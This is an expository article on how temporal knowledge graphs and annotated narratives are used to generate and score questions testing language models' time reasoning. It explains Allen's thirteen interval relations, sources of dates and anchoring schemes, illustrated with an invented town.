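# Temporal knowledge graphs as a source of questions for testing time-aware reasoning in language models

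## Temporal knowledge graphs and the questions they can answer

A knowledge graph is a database in which every entry links two things by a named relation, such as a person to an office or a player to a club. A temporal knowledge graph also gives the date on which each fact happened or the period for which it held, which an ordinary graph leaves out. Since about 2018, researchers have drawn test questions from temporal knowledge graphs, first for question-answering systems built for the task and later for language models. They do so largely because the dates let a short program work out the answers, such as who held an office when a bridge opened or which of two terms ended first, so nobody has to write the answer key by hand.

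### Facts with dates

*ChronoQG* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a temporal knowledge graph as sets of entities, relations, times and temporal facts. Each temporal fact has the form (subject, relation, object, time). The time is a single moment for a point fact, such as the opening of a bridge, and has a start and an end for an interval fact, such as a term of office. Many papers instead use five parts, (subject, relation, object, start, end), and give a point fact the same start and end.

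The survey *Event-Centric Temporal Knowledge Graph Construction* describes a less common design, in which events are the nodes and the links between them are "before" or "after". Someone has to enter or extract the order of events in this design, whereas in the usual design the order follows from the dates.

The six facts below are about an invented town, Velden. Its people and offices are also invented, so the answers can't come from a reader's prior knowledge or a model's training data.

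| Subject | Relation | Object | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Roth | mayor of | Velden | 1998–2004 |
| Karl Moen | mayor of | Velden | 2004–2010 |
| Lea Stahl | mayor of | Velden | 2010–2016 |
| Karl Moen | chair of | Harbour Board | 2002–2007 |
| Lea Stahl | member of | Council | 2003–2010 |
| Velden Bridge | significant event | opening | 2006 |

To answer "Who was mayor of Velden when Velden Bridge opened?", a program first looks up the year the bridge opened, 2006. It then collects everyone the graph links to Velden by "mayor of" (Roth, Moen and Stahl) and keeps those whose term started no later than 2006 and ended no earlier. Only Moen remains, so his name becomes the gold answer, the one the test counts as correct. With a different office and event, the same procedure produces another question and its answer. Saxena, Chakrabarti and Talukdar (2021) used this method at scale in *Question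 Answering Over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*. They wrote 30 question templates over five relations and, for each template, a procedure that extracts all its answers from the graph. After rewording the templates, they had 410,000 questions.

This works because, when dates are written as integers, comparing two numbers gives the order of two events. The computer scientist James Allen made this observation in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983), long before anyone used it for testing. He thought dates were the best approach when every event has one, but he looked for another because many events in the stories and conversations that interested him have no date, only a place before or after some other event.

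The calculation also depends on the graph being complete. The same program would name Roth as the first mayor of Velden only because the graph holds no earlier one. Real graphs have similar gaps. Wikidata, the source for *COMPLEXTEMPQA* (Gruber, Färber and colleagues, 2024), leaves out minor events such as small earthquakes. For questions about how often a type of event had occurred in a given period, the researchers therefore counted only events above a threshold, such as a minimum number of deaths. Questions about the first, the last or the total need the whole list, so a missing fact is more likely to affect their answers than the answer to a question about one office on one date.

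### Thirteen ways to place two intervals

Questions about order need terms for how two periods relate in time, and nearly everyone in this field takes them from Allen's paper. Each endpoint of an interval X can fall in five places relative to an interval Y: before Y, at its start, inside it, at its end, or after it. This gives 25 combinations for the two endpoints, but only 15 are possible because X cannot end before it starts. Two of those are excluded because they would reduce X to a single moment at the start or end of Y. The remaining 13 relations are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

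*Allen's Interval Calculus* (Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner, 2016) expresses each relation as an ordering of the two intervals' four endpoints. In the table, X runs from x₁ to x₂ and Y from y₁ to y₂. Six of the relations have a different relation as their reverse, and "equals" is its own reverse.

| X to Y | Order of the endpoints | Y to X | Example from Velden (X, then Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | x₁ < x₂ < y₁ < y₂ | after | Roth's term as mayor, Stahl's term as mayor |
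| meets | x₁ < x₂ = y₁ < y₂ | met by | Roth's term as mayor, Moen's term as mayor |
| overlaps | x₁ < y₁ < x₂ < y₂ | overlapped by | Moen's chairmanship, Moen's term as mayor |
| starts | x₁ = y₁ < x₂ < y₂ | started by | none |
| during | y₁ < x₁ < x₂ < y₂ | contains | none |
| finishes | y₁ < x₁ < x₂ = y₂ | finished by | Moen's term as mayor, Stahl's council membership |
| equals | x₁ = y₁ < x₂ = y₂ | equals | none |

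Some of Allen's relation names have narrower meanings than the everyday words. Moen chaired the Harbour Board from 2002 to 2007 and was mayor from 2004 to 2010, so the chairmanship overlaps the mayoralty in Allen's sense. In ordinary English, the mayoralty also overlaps Stahl's time on the Council, which ran from 2003 to 2010. In Allen's terms, however, the mayoralty "finishes" Stahl's time on the Council, because it began later and ended in the same year. If Moen had chaired the Board from 2004 to 2007, the chairmanship would "start" the mayoralty, and if Moen had chaired it from 2005 to 2007, the chairmanship would fall "during" the mayoralty.

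English prepositions are even coarser. *TEQUILA* (Jia, Abujabal and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that answers temporal questions by comparing start and end dates. Its test for "before" requires the answer's period to end no later than the other begins, so it covers both "before" and "meets" in Allen's terms. The paper also notes that a plural can change a question's meaning. The answer to "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?" is every earlier team, while the answer to "Which team…" is probably only the last one. In Velden, "the mayors before Stahl" are Roth and Moen, while "the mayor before Stahl" is Moen.

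Comparing a point fact with an interval is simpler, since the point can only fall in one of the five places. The opening of Velden Bridge in 2006 lies after Roth's term, inside Moen's and before Stahl's. Two points allow just three relations: earlier, equal and later. Points need these separate lists because the table of thirteen stops working when a point is treated as an interval of zero length. If the bridge had opened in 2004, its interval would end where Moen's term begins, as "meets" requires. It would also begin where Moen's term begins and end sooner, as "starts" requires, so two relations that are supposed to be exclusive would both hold. Allen ruled this case out by requiring every interval to start before it ends. Liu and colleagues store point facts as zero-length intervals but keep separate relations for comparing them: thirteen for two intervals, five for a point against an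 interval, five for an interval against a point and three for two points. To these 26 they add three operations that rank a set of facts by start, end or duration, for questions about the earliest, latest or longest.

Interval boundaries cause a related difficulty. When asked who was mayor of Velden in 2004, the program above returns both Roth and Moen. Allen discussed the same problem using a lamp that is switched on. At the moment of switching, the lamp is both on and off if both periods include that moment, and neither on nor off if neither period does. A rule that intervals include their start and exclude their end would avoid this, but Allen thought it artificial. In a graph that records only years, the rule would also wrongly exclude Roth, who presumably served for part of 2004.

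A graph's granularity is the unit in which it records dates, and a finer one usually helps. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, give the example of the Japanese politician Hirofumi Yoshimura, who was mayor of Osaka until March 2019 and governor of Osaka Prefecture from April. The question "Which position did he hold in 2019?" has two right answers, but the same question about July 2019 has only one. A finer unit can also change the relation between two terms of office. If Roth had left in March 2004 and Moen had arrived in May, a graph that records days would put Roth's term before Moen's, while a graph that records years would have the two terms meeting.

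### Where the dates come from

Most of the question sets come from Wikidata, the free knowledge base that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia. Contributors can attach details, called qualifiers, to a statement. According to Wikidata's help page, they should use "start time" and "end time" for a period and "point in time" for a moment. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) gives the example of George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, which has the start time 1960 and the end time 1965. At the beginning of 2025, Falquet and Aljalbout counted about 332 million statements with qualifiers out of 1.6 billion, or roughly 20%. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 48% of qualifiers relate to time. Most Wikidata statements are therefore undated, and a question set can draw only on those with dates.

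Saxena and colleagues built the CronQuestions graph for their question set by selecting 328,000 facts about 125,000 entities from Wikidata and reducing every date to the year. About 5,000 of the facts are events such as the Second World War (1939–1945), added so that questions could refer to them, as in who was president "during World War II". Keeping only the year makes start and end dates less accurate. The paper's sample entry dates Barack Obama's presidency from 2008 to 2016, although it began in January 2009 and ended in January 2017, so a program using that entry would count Obama as president in 2008.

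YAGO is a graph that software extracts from Wikipedia. Its dates were written by people and range in precision from a day to a year, depending on the article. EventKG combines data on historical and contemporary events from several such sources. The first version, which Gottschalk and Demidova released with *EventKG* (2018), held more than 690,000 events. By March 2019, according to *Event-QA* (2020), a second version had reached 970,000 events and 2.8 million temporal relations, drawn from Wikidata, YAGO, the similar graph DBpedia and some semi-structured pages. Most of its facts are dated to the day.

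ICEWS and GDELT, by contrast, consist of events that software codes from news reports. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, contains mainly political events between named actors, such as one government criticising another, each dated to the day. GDELT covers the world's news on a far larger scale. Its first version alone contains over a quarter of a billion records, and its second adds new material every 15 minutes, so no person checks each date.

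In news data, the date an event is reported can differ from the date it took place. According to the GDELT Project's *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading* page, the first version's files group events by the day they took place up to the end of March 2013, and by the day the software found them in the news from 1 April 2013. Each record has a separate field for the day of the event, but a user might mistake the file's date for it. Because more than 97% of events appear in the news within 24 hours, the resulting graph would nearly always be right to within a day, but it would be badly wrong for old events that the press mentions late. If the first article about Velden Bridge to reach such a system dated from 2011, a graph ordered by report date would put the opening in 2011, and the program would name Stahl as the mayor at the time.

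An event's date does not establish how long the resulting fact holds. A news graph may contain the event "Moen takes office" with the right day in 2004, but Moen may no longer have been mayor in 2008. To settle that, the program needs an end date or a default assumption that things stay as they are until something changes them. Allen wanted such a default for everyday reasoning, but it is not certain enough for an answer key. For example, a car parked this morning is presumably still there, though someone may have towed it. Graphs of intervals, like those drawn from Wikidata, therefore suit questions about who held what and when, and graphs of news events suit questions about which event came first.

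### Open-book and closed-book testing

A language model that cannot answer who was mayor when a bridge opened may lack the dates, or it may have them and compare them wrongly. A closed-book test, which gives the model only the question, cannot distinguish between these failures. An open-book test puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so missing facts cannot explain a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues ran both tests on TempReason, a question set they built from Wikidata, with two forms of the open-book test. In one, the model received the Wikipedia article about the person. In the other, which they call reasoning QA, it received a list of all the person's relevant posts or teams with start and end dates, in random order. On questions like "What team did Lionel Messi play for in 2010?", the version of ChatGPT they tested gave exactly the right answer 6.5% of the time from the question alone,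 8.5% with the article and 47.5% with the dated list. T5, a much smaller model they had trained on such questions, scored 1.4%, 14.8% and 82.6% under the same three conditions.

Most of the closed-book failures therefore came from missing facts. The article helped ChatGPT very little, which suggests that finding the right dates in a long text is a separate task from knowing them or comparing them. The ChatGPT figures come from only 200 questions per setting, and all these models are now old, so the comparison between settings is useful, but the scores don't show what current models can do.

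A right answer in a closed-book test is also ambiguous, because a model whose training text contained the sentence "Moen succeeded Roth" could name Moen's predecessor without comparing any dates. A model can even answer some questions without knowing the fact. For example, one TempReason question asks which position Nicholas Budgen held before "Member of the 46th Parliament of the United Kingdom", and changing 46th to 45th gives the answer. The model that Tan and colleagues trained scored 51.4% closed-book on questions about positions held before or after another, and 0.6% on the other before-and-after questions.

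### From TempQuestions to language models

The early question sets tested systems built to search a graph. TempQuestions (2018) collected 1,271 temporal questions from three existing sets, with answers from Freebase, a graph that does not date its facts uniformly. Jia and colleagues tested their system TEQUILA on it. TEQUILA splits a question such as "Where did Neymar play before he joined Barcelona?" into two simpler ones, passes them to an existing question-answering system and compares the resulting dates. It raised one such system's average F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, from 27.2 to 36.7. CronQuestions (2021) added a proper temporal graph and enough questions to train on. Saxena and colleagues' system, which ranks every entity and date in the graph as a possible answer, put a correct one first for 65% of these questions, against 7 or 8% for the language models of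 the day, which had no access to the graph. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TimelineKGQA* that a purpose-built system reached 97% in 2023, which left little room to measure further progress in such systems. TempReason, published the same year, tested language models, which have to produce the answer as text instead of picking it from a list of known entities. Later sets have mostly tested language models too. Gruber and colleagues generated over 100 million questions and tried a range of models on them, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TIME*, compared models trained to reason at length before answering with models that answer directly.

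## Attaching dates to events in a narrative

The facts that question sets take from Wikidata already have dates, but those in a novel, a history or a hospital record often don't. Anyone who builds a temporal knowledge graph from such a text must first work out when each event happened, a step researchers call anchoring. Each event gets a date, or an earliest and a latest possible date when the text leaves some doubt. Mistakes in anchoring end up in the answer key, because the program that computes the answers treats every date in the graph as correct.

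Here is a short account of some events in Velden, the invented town from the previous section:

> The harbour flooded in the spring of 2005. Stahl had joined the council two years earlier. She met Moen the week after the flood, and by the time the bridge opened they no longer spoke.

A reader can follow this easily, but only the flood has a calendar date, and that date covers a whole season. The second sentence goes back two years. The date of the meeting depends on the date of the flood, and Stahl and Moen stopped speaking sometime before the bridge opened, an event the passage doesn't date.

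### Why stories and reports are hard to date

Some narratives contain almost no time expressions (words that name a time, such as "last August" or "two years earlier"). Zhang and Xue (2018), in *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations*, compared 115 Chinese news articles with 120 Grimm fairy tales in Chinese. The news articles had 1,167 time expressions for 4,807 events, or about one for every four events. The fairy tales had 131 for 10,976 events, or about one for every 84, and two thirds of these expressions were as vague as "once upon a time".

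Without dates, a reader relies mostly on the order of telling, which flashbacks make unreliable. *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky, 2019) gives the example of a man who returns to New York and later buys a cinema ticket for a film whose book he "had already" read. He clearly read the book before he saw the film, but he may have read it before or after he came back to the city. Durations are often just as uncertain. If a woman walks into a café and finds a friend working there, the friend may have started hours earlier and may stay for hours after the woman leaves.

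Words that seem to name a definite time can vary in meaning by language and place. Su, Howard and Bethard (2025) note in their review of the field, *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application*, that Brazilian Portuguese speakers often use "evening" and "night" for the same hours, while speakers of other languages distinguish them. "Spring" means different months in Oslo and Buenos Aires.

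Planned and hypothetical events can cause a worse error than a wrong date, because a program may add an event to the graph that never happened. *TIMELINE* (Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) discusses the sentence "She planned to attend the conference yesterday". The planning took place, but she may never have attended, so the graph should not record her attendance as fact.

### From words to dates

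Anchoring starts with finding the events. Annotators who follow TimeML, the most widely used annotation standard, mark the word that expresses each event, such as the verb "joined" or the noun "flood". The Velden passage mentions the flood once as a verb and once as a noun, and both mentions must lead to the same entry in the graph. Annotators also need to decide at this stage how to treat planned, negated and hypothetical events. Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro leave them out, while Rogers and colleagues mark them as a separate type and keep them off the main timeline.

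The next task is to find the time expressions and normalise them (convert them to a standard format). "February 25, 2024" becomes 2024-02-25 whatever the surrounding text. To convert "two years earlier" to a date, the annotator needs a reference point, a direction and an amount. The phrase usually gives the direction and amount but not the reference point, which is commonly the document creation time (the date the text was written or published), the previous date in the text or another event.

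Some events then get a date directly from a time expression, as the flood does. Others get theirs from their relation to an event that already has one. Suppose every event has an earliest possible date E and a latest possible date L, and the text places event B between m and n days after event A. The dates of each event then limit those of the other:

- E(B) can be no earlier than E(A) + m, and L(B) no later than L(A) + n.
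- E(A) can be no earlier than E(B) − n, and L(A) no later than L(B) − m.

If we know from the text only that A came before B, then B can't be earlier than E(A) and A can't be later than L(B). A program applies these rules to every pair of related events and repeats them until no date changes. The date of a later event can therefore narrow the possible dates of an earlier one. If a letter showed that Stahl met Moen on 20 March 2005, and "the week after" the flood means one to seven days after it, the flood would have to fall between 13 and 19 March.

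The remaining uncertainty is real, and the graph needs some way to record it. Keeping both the earliest and the latest possible date preserves the most information. Some systems instead store a single date and a reliability label, which takes less space but can hide the range of dates the text allows.

### Where relative expressions point

The right reference point depends heavily on the kind of text. Sun, Rumshisky and Uzuner (2015), in *Normalization of Relative and Incomplete Temporal Expressions in Clinical Narratives*, measured this in three collections: TimeBank (news articles), WikiWars (22 Wikipedia articles on the history of wars) and a set of hospital discharge summaries. Dates and times that a reader can't interpret without context, because they are relative ("the next day") or incomplete ("at 6am"), made up 54% of the dates and times in the news articles and 36% in each of the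 other two collections.

| | News (TimeBank) | War histories (WikiWars) | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference point** | | | |
| Document creation time | 96% | 1% | admission date 53%, discharge date 16% |
| Previous time expression | 2% | 93% | 37% |
| Previous complete date | 1% | 2% | 35% |
| None of these | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| **Position relative to the reference point** | | | |
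| Before | 38% | 12% | 11% |
| After | 6% | 55% | 46% |
| At the same time or during | 55% | 30% | 41% |

The percentages for the discharge summaries add up to more than 100% because two reference points can be the same date, for instance when the previous time expression is the admission date. These figures come from 190 summaries. In another 120, the share that pointed to the admission date was 59%.

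A program can therefore do well on news by counting everything from the date of publication, and well on histories by counting from the last date mentioned. Swapping the two rules would cause serious errors. If the Velden passage came from an article published in 2012, the news rule would turn "two years earlier" into 2010, which is the year Stahl left the council according to the example graph.

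Neither rule is enough for the hospital records. In one record, a patient has a heart operation on 26 April, comes off the ventilator "the next day" and receives a transfusion on "postoperative day two". The transfusion took place on 28 April, two days after the operation, but a program that counted two days from the previous expression, "the next day", would put it on 29 April. Doctors keep counting from an important event even after mentioning other dates, so the program has to identify that event.

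People can usually tell which reference point a time expression uses. Two annotators who independently worked through half of the 120 summaries chose the same one for 94.7% of the expressions. They had more trouble working out the date, because some hospital staff call the day of an operation "day 1" and others use that name for the following day. The program that Sun and colleagues built produced the right date for only 57% of the expressions whose reference point and direction it had identified correctly. Allowing an error of one day either way for these numbered days raised the figure to 82%. A question that asks for the exact day of such an event may therefore have two defensible answers.

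### What annotators record

Researchers have tried several ways of recording the timing of events, and each leaves something out. In TimeML, annotators link two events, or an event and a time expression, with relations modelled on Allen's thirteen interval relations. The annotators of TimeBank, the first collection to use TimeML, linked only the pairs they thought important, so most pairs have no label. Agreement between annotators was only about 55%. When a question is about an unlabelled pair, a program can answer it only by inferring the order from other links.

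TimeBank-Dense, which covers 36 of the TimeBank articles, was meant to close these gaps. Its annotators labelled every pair in the same sentence or in neighbouring ones, with 64% agreement. This produced 12,715 relations, about twice as many as in all of TimeBank. The scheme still leaves out pairs that are further apart, and extending it to whole documents would take a lot of work because a text with 100 events has 4,950 pairs. People who judge so many pairs one at a time also contradict themselves, for example by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. A later set, MATRES, reached 84% agreement on the same articles by comparing only when events start and by separating actual events from intended and hypothetical ones. It covers only events expressed by verbs.

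Zhang and Xue avoid the growth in the number of pairs by giving every event exactly one reference time. This can be a date, another event or a general period such as "the past", and annotators choose whichever places the event most precisely. If a boy arrives at school and walks to his classroom, and then class begins, the reference time for the start of class is the walk, because it is more precise than his arrival. These links form a tree. Leaving states aside, 99% of events in the fairy tales have another event as their reference time, compared with 65% in the news. Annotators agreed well on the reference time, with F1 scores of 0.86 for the news and 0.83 for the tales. When the relation also had to match, the scores were 0.79 and 0.72.

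The tree's drawback is that an event can't have two reference times. If the Velden passage dated the bridge to 2006, the opening would depend on that date. The end of Stahl and Moen's conversations could then depend on their meeting, which gives the earliest date for that end, or on the opening, which gives the latest, but not on both. Su and colleagues describe a later version that allows each event one reference event and one reference date. That version still couldn't include both links here, since the meeting and the opening are both events.

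In NarrativeTime, annotators place events on a timeline as they read, rather than labelling them in pairs, and software then derives the relations. Events come in several types. A bounded event fits between its neighbours on the timeline, while an unbounded one, such as the friend working in the café, includes a known moment but has no known start or end. An event of uncertain position, such as reading the book before seeing the film, goes on a side branch attached to the main timeline at the one point the text specifies.

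The main gain from using a timeline is speed. Rogers and colleagues report that an annotator can process a 350-word text in under 30 minutes. They estimate that ordering five consecutive events takes one action on the timeline, compared with 20 if the annotator links every pair. Five events told with flashbacks take five actions on the timeline. These estimates count the clicks each method would need, because nobody has timed comparable teams. Agreement on fiction was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The drawback is that the timeline distinguishes only "before", "after" and "roughly simultaneous", so it can't support a question about whether one event started or finished another.

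None of these schemes requires a calendar date for each event. Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro do require one. They took 48 articles from *The Times* of London, told their annotators when each was published and asked them to choose one of six options for every event:

1. If the text gives the exact date, or lets the annotator count to it from the date of publication ("last Friday"), enter that day.
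2. If the text gives only a month or a year ("last August"), enter a partial date such as 2020-08-XX.
3. If the text gives no time but the event clearly happened around the time of publication, enter the day before publication.
4. If the event lies in the future, enter the day after publication, or the day that the text names ("next Friday").
5. If the event lies in the past and the text doesn't date it, use background or outside knowledge to find the date.
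6. Otherwise, mark the date as unknown.

The third option is based on the idea that a daily newspaper mostly reports the previous 24 hours, and a weekly publication the previous week. This is a sensible guess, but it gives a precise date to an event that the text doesn't date. The annotators therefore also answer seven questions about each event, such as whether it happened around the time of publication and whether it came before another event in the same sentence. A program uses the dates and these answers to label every pair of events in the article as before, after, equal or vague. If two events both happened around the time of publication, the program generally doesn't use their dates to order them. The default date thus does little harm to questions about order, but a question such as "On what date did the strategists say this?" would have the guess as its gold answer.

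Annotators agreed closely on the resulting relations, with a kappa of 0.87. Two of them gave opposite orders to only 19 of 2,142 pairs. However, much of their agreement was that pairs were vague, a label they both gave to 1,268 of these pairs and which applies to 61% of pairs in the whole collection. The scheme also dates only the start of an event that lasts, so it can't supply the end dates that interval facts need. Its date format can't record a season either, so an annotator would have to enter the Velden flood as 2005-XX-XX.

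| Scheme | What annotators record | What they give up | Agreement on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeML, in TimeBank | Relations between selected pairs | Most pairs | 55% |
| TimeBank-Dense | Relations between all nearby pairs | Distant pairs | 64% |
| Dependency tree | One reference time per event | Any second constraint | F1 0.79 (news), 0.72 (tales) |
| NarrativeTime | A place on a timeline | Fine distinctions between relations | kappa 0.58 |
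| TIMELINE | A date for each event, plus answers about order | End dates | kappa 0.87 |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the schemes, because the measures and the texts differ. Modern fiction, for example, is harder to order than a newspaper report. Rogers and colleagues also counted agreement over all possible pairs of events in a story, while TimeBank-Dense covers only nearby pairs. For an answer key, agreement matters less than whether the scheme keeps the information the questions need. TIMELINE's dates suit questions about when something happened, while NarrativeTime's branches are better for stories where the order is clear but the dates aren't.

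### The same choices in language-model pipelines

Language models can now do this work from written instructions, and those instructions have to settle the same issues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IA-RAG*, describe a system that extracts dated facts from documents so that a language model can look them up when it answers a question. Their instructions tell the model to keep a stack of reference times. Each time it reads an explicit date it puts that date on top, and the date on top is the default reference point for the next relative expression. For unclear cases, the model should try these sources in order:

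1. the event with a date that comes immediately before
2. an earlier date in the same sentence or paragraph
3. the document's own date or heading
4. the sentences nearby

This order suits histories, where nearly every relative expression refers to the one before it. It suits news much less well because the document's date comes third, although a capable model may not follow the order for a phrase like "last Friday".

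The model then turns each time expression into a start date and an end date, and adds a "fuzzy" flag if the result is uncertain. "Early 2018" becomes 1 January to 30 April 2018, "mid 2018" becomes the next four months, and "late 2018" becomes the last four. All three get the flag. A year alone becomes 1 January to 31 December, which is fuzzy for a momentary event, such as an appointment, but exact for a state that lasted through the year.

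Marking a date as fuzzy is a weak substitute for giving the correct range, as the worked example in the instructions shows. There, a laboratory develops three prototypes from 2019 to 2021, and its director signs an agreement two months after the third is complete. The model answer dates the agreement to February 2022, marked as fuzzy, on the assumption that the third prototype was finished in 2021. But a prototype finished at any time in 2021 would put the agreement anywhere from March 2021 to February 2022, so the answer gives only the latest possible month instead of the whole range. It then dates a publication "later that year" to the last four months of 2022, though that year could equally be 2021. A question generator that used these dates would mark some correct answers wrong.

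Another problem with storing uncertain moments as intervals is that a flood on one unknown day in spring looks the same, apart from the flag, as one that lasted from March to May. The system works out Allen relations from the stored start and end dates, so it could record that the Velden flood "overlaps" the meeting that followed it.

Wang and colleagues try to narrow fuzzy dates afterwards. The model receives a group of related facts and may shorten a fuzzy interval if the other facts justify it, but it may not widen one or use outside knowledge. Without this step, the system's accuracy on questions fell from 61.7% to 60.8% on one question set, 80.2% to 79.7% on another and 66.0% to 63.5% on a third. The third set had the largest drop, but it has only 329 questions, so the drop amounts to about eight answers. The step probably helps a little, but accuracy on questions only indirectly measures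 whether the dates are right.

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, take a more cautious approach to hospital discharge summaries. One stage of their system lists the events in a summary, and the next gives each event one of four tags, on the principle that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one":

- **Exact**: the description of the event itself contains a date.
- **Approximate**: the date follows from the patient's admission, discharge or birth, or from a date elsewhere in the summary.
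- **Pre-admission**: the event or condition began before the hospital stay and has no date that the model can work out.
- **Indeterminate**: none of the other tags fits.

An approximate date should be no more precise than the text it is based on. If a patient admitted in January 2010 gave up smoking "7 years ago", the model should write 2003 and leave out the month. An undated event during the hospital stay gets the whole stay as its date range. This separates dates stated in the text from dates the model inferred, which would let a question writer use only the stated ones.

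To evaluate the system, Zhang and colleagues had people check all 15,891 events that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted from 52 summaries, with two psychiatric clinicians guiding the decisions. They found 629 errors, 608 of which concerned time, and 50 of the 52 summaries had at least one error. About 96% of the events had an acceptable tag and date. That is a good result, but "pre-admission" with no date also counts as correct, so the figure doesn't show how many events have a precise date. Checking the model's output may also have made people more willing to accept a plausible date than if they had dated the events themselves.

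A second language model, used as a judge, found 602 timing errors, almost the same number as the human checkers, but the two disagreed substantially about which events were wrong. The human checkers found 175 cases in which the system had dated something that should have had no date, mostly medicines the patient was already taking at home, and the judge missed 169 of them. Anyone who uses a model to check dates should compare its verdicts with human ones event by event, since matching totals can be a coincidence.

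### Dating the Velden passage

The next step is to date the events in the passage at the start of this section. If spring runs from March to May, the flood happened between 1 March and 31 May 2005. The other dates follow from the flood's date and from the example graph, which gives 2006 as the year the bridge opened.

| Event | Clue | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl joins the council | two years before the flood | 1 March 2003 | 31 May 2003 |
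| The harbour floods | spring of 2005 | 1 March 2005 | 31 May 2005 |
| Stahl meets Moen | one to seven days after the flood | 2 March 2005 | 7 June 2005 |
| They stop speaking | after the meeting, before the opening | 2 March 2005 | 31 December 2006 |
| The bridge opens | 2006 in the graph | 1 January 2006 | 31 December 2006 |

Two of these rows depend on how strictly the text is read. Exact calendar arithmetic, as in IA-RAG, puts Stahl's arrival on the council in the spring of 2003. Under CliniCIRCA's rule, "two years earlier" is precise only to the year, so the range would be the whole of 2003. The wider range is safer, since people rarely mean exactly 24 months. "The week after the flood" could also mean the next calendar week, from Monday to Sunday, which would make 12 June the latest possible date for the meeting. The row for the end of their conversations assumes they were still on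 speaking terms when they met.

A question has a determinate answer if every set of dates that fits the text and the graph gives the same answer. Some questions about the passage pass this test and others don't:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did Stahl and Moen meet before the bridge opened? | Yes | They met by June 2005, and the bridge opened in January 2006 at the earliest. |
| Who was mayor when the harbour flooded? | Moen | His term covers the whole of 2005. |
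| Did the flood come before the meeting? | Yes | The passage gives the order. |
| In which month did they meet? | Not determinate | Any month from March to June 2005 is possible. |
| In which month did they stop speaking? | Not determinate | Any of the 22 months from March 2005 to December 2006 is possible. |

The question about the mayor shows that an uncertain date can still give a certain answer, as long as nothing relevant changes within the range. The date ranges for the flood and the meeting overlap almost completely, so a program that compared only the earliest and latest dates could not determine their order. The graph therefore has to store the statement that the meeting followed the flood, as well as the dates derived from it.

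A generator that runs this test can drop the questions that fail it or search for a version that passes. "In which year did they stop speaking?" still fails because both 2005 and 2006 are possible, but "Had they stopped speaking by the end of 2006?" passes, and the answer is yes.

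## How accurately models recover a narrative's timeline

Dating the five events in the Velden passage by hand takes a few minutes, but a large question set needs hundreds of passages. Its makers will probably want a language model to date the events, and any mistake the model makes can become a wrong gold answer. In the most detailed measurement so far, from October 2026, the best of five inexpensive models correctly identified about four in five relations between events in short passages. It did much worse on passages with many events, and all five models almost always failed to recognise when two events partly overlapped.

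### Earlier tests

*Formulation Comparison for Timeline Construction using LLMs* (Hasegawa, Kandukuri and colleagues, 2024) introduced TimeSET, a set of 50 Wikinews articles whose main events annotators put in order. The annotations record order because dates alone don't always show which event came first, as with the flood and the meeting in Velden.

Llama 2 and Flan-T5 were asked about these events in four ways, from true-or-false statements about single pairs of events to a request for the whole timeline. Flan-T5 did best with the true-or-false statements, but no method was best for every model. The true-or-false method needs 126 prompts for an article with seven events, instead of one. Two annotators who both worked on three of the articles disagreed much more about which events belonged on the timeline than about their order. Their agreement on order was 0.90 out of 1 for events they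 had both marked, but 0.50 when the score included events that only one of them had marked.

*Narrative-of-Thought* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2024) gave models a goal and a shuffled list of events, with no story, and asked for a graph showing which events come before which. On lists of everyday activities, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 63.9, compared with 89.3 for people. Llama 3, a much smaller model, improved from 25.1 to 39.5 when it was asked to write a short story about the events first. This test mostly measures whether a model knows how such activities usually go, rather than whether it can work out the order of events from a text.

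*Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) did start from documents. It had a model produce the whole graph in one call, repeated the call several times and used an optimisation program to choose the most likely set of relations that had no contradictions. All three projects used only a few broad relations, such as "before" and "after", and the models of 2024 are now old.

### A relation for every pair of events

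*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tests models on all thirteen of Allen's relations. The researchers wrote 360 English passages, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and assigned a relation to every pair of events. Each passage has between 8 and 78 events, for a total of 7,627 events and 101,880 pairs. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so a model has to rely mostly on tense and on phrases such as "two weeks after".

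Each model received a passage, a numbered list of its events and definitions of the relations. It had to return a table with one row and one column per event, so a passage with 78 events required 6,084 cells.

Every pair of events appears in this table twice. If the upper half lists the flood as "before" the meeting, the lower half should list the meeting as "after" the flood. The researchers scored the upper half against their own annotations and used the lower half to check whether each answer matched its converse (the same relation seen from the other event).

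Before querying any model, the researchers fixed the prompt, the gold relations, the main score, seven hypotheses and the parser that reads the models' tables. They recorded these choices themselves, without an outside timestamp, so the record is weaker evidence than a public registration. However, the results contradicted three of the hypotheses, so it is less likely that the researchers wrote them afterwards.

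The parser discards any row with the wrong number of symbols, even one too many, because the symbols can't be matched to columns. The only exception is a row that omits just the dash in the cell pairing an event with itself. Every missing cell counts as wrong.

### Why accuracy misleads

In the scored half of the gold tables, 60.7% of pairs are "before" and 18.2% are "after". Each list gives events mostly in the order the story tells them, and most stories are told largely in chronological order. A program that always answers "before", without reading the passage, therefore has an accuracy of 0.607.

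The researchers chose macro-F1 as their main score because it gives this program little credit. For each relation, they calculate:

- **Precision**: the share of pairs given this label by the model that have it in the gold table.
- **Recall**: the share of pairs with this label in the gold table that the model also gives it.
- **F1**: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

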